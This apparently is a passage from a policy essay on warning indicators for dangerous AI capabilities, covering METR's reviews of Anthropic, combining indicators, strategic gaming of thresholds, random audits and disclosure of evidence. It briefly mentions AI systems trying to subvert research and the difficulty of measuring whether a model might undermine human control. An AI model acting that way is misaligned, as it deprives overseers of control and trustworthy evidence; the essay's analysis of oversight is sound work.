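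Bot Mutiny reports that METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for 11 weeks. METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free. Anthropic compared the new arrangement to the examiners that regulators station in the largest banks. But bank examiners have legal powers, while METR depends on the company's continued consent.

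Reviewers with access have already found weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report from February and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered poor evidence because of its sample size, its wording and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions. According to Brinsa, after reading the private version of Anthropic's August report, METR also thought that describing the speed-up as a factor of "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

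Access alone is not enough. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said expertise and repeatable tests matter too. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worried that talk of auditing is premature because companies rarely make standardised claims that an auditor could prove false. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control.

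### Completed work

Finding a real, previously unknown software flaw is hard to fake because no answer exists that could have leaked. The work is also as messy as real work usually is. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Big Sleep, a Google DeepMind system that combined a language model with tools such as a debugger. It was the first language-model agent to find such a flaw.

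Big Sleep also shows why testing a model by itself can underestimate its abilities. Goemans and colleagues list three other sources of ability: more computing power while the model runs, better tools, and restricted assets such as classified data. They suggest asking what someone could get a model to do with given resources and time, and monitoring how people use it after release.

Completed work is a late indicator, because a discovery reveals an ability only after the ability exists. It may still come before serious harm. A discovery is also hard to repeat, because a later model can't find the same flaw for the first time. A company can't easily fake a discovery, but it can keep one secret or play down how much human experts helped.

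### Several indicators with different weaknesses

Kaplan wanted to track several measures instead of relying on pretraining loss. How much this helps depends on whether the measures share the same errors. Suppose *n* indicators have errors of the same typical size, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. Averaging them gives

error of the average = error of one indicator × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*).

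If one indicator's typical error is 1, the error of the average is:

| Correlation of errors | 2 indicators | 4 indicators | 20 indicators | Unlimited number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

The average of two indicators with unrelated errors is as accurate as the average of an unlimited number whose errors have a correlation of 0.5. Adding another programming benchmark to the time horizon and the Epoch index may therefore achieve little, since the same training can raise all three. If training inflates every score by the same amount, averaging doesn't reduce the inflation.

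The rule for combining alarms also matters. The next table uses two indicators with unrelated errors, each performing like the one in the 100-period example.

| Rule for raising the alarm | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One indicator alone | 80% | 10% | 47% |
| Either of two | 96% | 19% | 36% |
| Both of two | 64% | 1% | 88% |

If an alarm requires both indicators, a company that learns to suppress one can prevent the alarm from ever going off. Under the "either" rule, where one indicator is enough, the remaining indicator would still catch 80% of events. That rule is safer for dangers that companies have a reason to hide, if people can tolerate more false alarms.

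*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of how far AI has taken over AI research and how this affects progress and oversight. The measures include test scores, staff surveys, researchers' use of their time, incidents in which AI systems tried to subvert research, and computing's share of research spending. Leaked test questions would inflate the scores but leave the spending figures unchanged. A company would have to spend money to distort the spending figures, although changes in chip prices could also affect them.

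Some of the measures are more informative when read together. A company might reasonably let AI take part in more high-stakes decisions, but this would be worrying if defects in AI-produced work were also rising.

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect some of the figures confidentially, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. Such totals would protect individual companies but could hide a capability jump. If one of five equally large companies doubled its pace of research, the industry average would rise by only 20%.

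### Alarms for earlier skills

*Precursory Capabilities* (Apollo Research, 2025) proposes getting earlier warning of a dangerous ability by tracking the smaller skills a model must have first.

If a dangerous ability requires a skill, every model with that ability will have the skill, so an alarm for it can miss the danger only if the test fails to detect the skill. But many harmless models will have the skill too, which means more false alarms. Apollo therefore arranges skills in zones that lead up to a "red line". Alarms in the earlier zones give more notice but are less likely to be right.

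The main weakness is that experts have to guess which skills are necessary, and a model might reach the same ability by a route nobody expected. Apollo suggests that companies agree on the skills, first in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and then through standards bodies. A single company would also find it harder to rewrite shared definitions after an alarm.

### Uncertain thresholds and random audits

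When a threshold is fixed and public, a company knows exactly how far it has to move a reading. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game in which a "Jury" publishes a rule and a "Contestant" can then spend resources to change what the Jury sees.

Sometimes the Jury only needs to raise the passing score. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) gives an example in which people with a true score of at least 50 out of 100 are qualified. Passing brings one unit of benefit, and each faked point takes away a third of a unit. If the passing score is 52, someone with 49 would have to fake three points, which would cancel the benefit, so they have no reason to try. The rule then makes no mistakes, although qualified people with 50 or 51 have to fake extra points to pass.

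Raising the bar doesn't work if it can't go high enough. Suppose a test of AI models has only two results, "safe" and "dangerous", and half of all models are dangerous. Approval is worth $100 million to a company, and disguising a dangerous model costs $50 million. If a regulator approves every model that tests as "safe" and no others, every company with a dangerous model will disguise it. The regulator will then approve every model, and half of them will be dangerous.

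Now suppose the regulator approves every model that reads "safe" and a random half of those that read "dangerous". Disguising a model raises its chance of approval from 50% to 100%, which is worth $50 million. That is no more than the disguise costs, so companies have no reason to cheat, and the regulator is right 75% of the time. The numbers follow another of Braverman and Garg's examples. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) notes that the best random rule can beat the best fixed one and never does worse, which makes sense because a fixed rule is a random one with probabilities of 0% and 100%.

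The drawback is that the regulator knowingly approves half of the dangerous models. Once companies were reporting honestly, it would be under great pressure to reject them all, and companies that expected this would go back to cheating. Braverman and Garg prove that, under their assumptions, a random rule that beats every fixed one is unstable unless whoever sets the rule can commit to it. The law may also require the regulator to treat identical readings equally.

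Their alternative is to make the readings themselves noisier, for example by limiting what the Jury can see. It is easier to stick to a rule about collecting information than to ignore information already collected. An AI evaluator could do something similar by drawing each test's tasks at random from a large hidden pool, though the noise would also make honest readings less precise.

Random audits avoid approving models known to be dangerous. In the earlier carmaker example, with its penalty of €5,000 per car, gaming stops being cheaper than a real improvement once the chance of detection exceeds 5.9%. Auditing one car model in 16 would therefore be enough if audits always detected gaming. If they detected it only half the time, the regulator would have to audit one in eight. A regulator that never catches anyone may be tempted to stop auditing, so the law should set a minimum audit rate.

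### Rules and records

A warning is easy to score afterwards only if someone writes down in advance what counts as an alarm, what event it predicts, and the shortest and longest acceptable lead times. None of these designs requires this, but companies already do part of it when they set capability thresholds.

Sarma and colleagues suggest concrete triggers for revising plans, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks on its own, or AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. The first could serve as an alarm and the second as the event it predicts. A usable rule would also name an evaluator to decide whether each has happened, and might count the alarm as correct if the event followed within 3 to 18 months. Setting the window in advance would prevent people from choosing the most flattering one later, as they can with Greenblatt's warning about 2025. If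 a company changes a definition, evaluators can still score old alarms under the old wording.

A fixed rule doesn't solve the problem of averted events. Sarma and colleagues recommend making a separate forecast for each decision people might take. For example, a forecaster could put the chance of a serious attack at 40% if a company does nothing and 10% if it adds specified safeguards. If the company adds them and no attack follows, the 40% forecast is treated as untested rather than as a false alarm.

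To know which forecast applies, evaluators need a log of every response, including decisions to do nothing. Suppose companies did nothing after ten alarms, and serious harm followed six of them. They responded quickly to another ten, and serious harm followed two. If the two groups were otherwise similar, the quick responses prevented about four events. If companies responded fastest to the worst dangers, the true number was probably higher, so the log should also record how severe each danger looked before anyone responded. Keeping the log takes little work, but it could embarrass a company that ignored an alarm.

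### Secrecy and accountability

Keeping test questions secret makes gaming harder but prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in them. Researchers could look for errors in MMLU because its questions were public, and independent analysts could check METR's trend because METR had published its data. A government that delays a company's product because of a test score will also find it hard to defend the test if the company can't examine it.

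Braverman and Garg don't consider secrecy a practical answer to gaming, because information leaks over time and people increasingly expect to know the rules that affect them.

Evaluators can hide the questions but publish nearly everything else, including the scoring method, the false-positive rate and every result. They can release a small sample of questions now and the rest when they retire the test. To prove that the questions haven't changed, they could publish a cryptographic fingerprint in advance, which is a short code that anyone can later recompute from the released text. Developers could still learn what to practise from a description of the tasks.

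Companies have other reasons for keeping their own evidence secret. Anthropic argues that some of it could help malicious actors or reveal commercially sensitive details of its training. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's first Frontier Risk Report. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies could approve which non-public evidence appeared in public (backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*).

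Anthropic's October terms are more open. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the company can't veto publication but can require redactions in narrow categories, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified. For the November assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR also listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore knew that the published case was incomplete, but couldn't judge how convincing the withheld evidence was.

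Cotra argues that safety standards can't develop if people have to rely on opaque judgment. But PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks* mentions METR's concern that forced disclosure might lead developers to avoid looking for dangers they would have to report. As a compromise, METR suggests sharing sensitive information only with governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries. Apollo similarly proposes that government AI safety institutes restrict information more tightly as an AI capability gets closer to a red line.

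Evidence of how a company made faster progress is the hardest to publish. Anthropic said it made its redactions to remove information that could speed up other developers. If that is right, publishing the full warning could help cause the acceleration it describes. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders can't tell how much each reason mattered. Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions but accepted them in exchange for getting the report, and suggested that Congress ask to see the full version.
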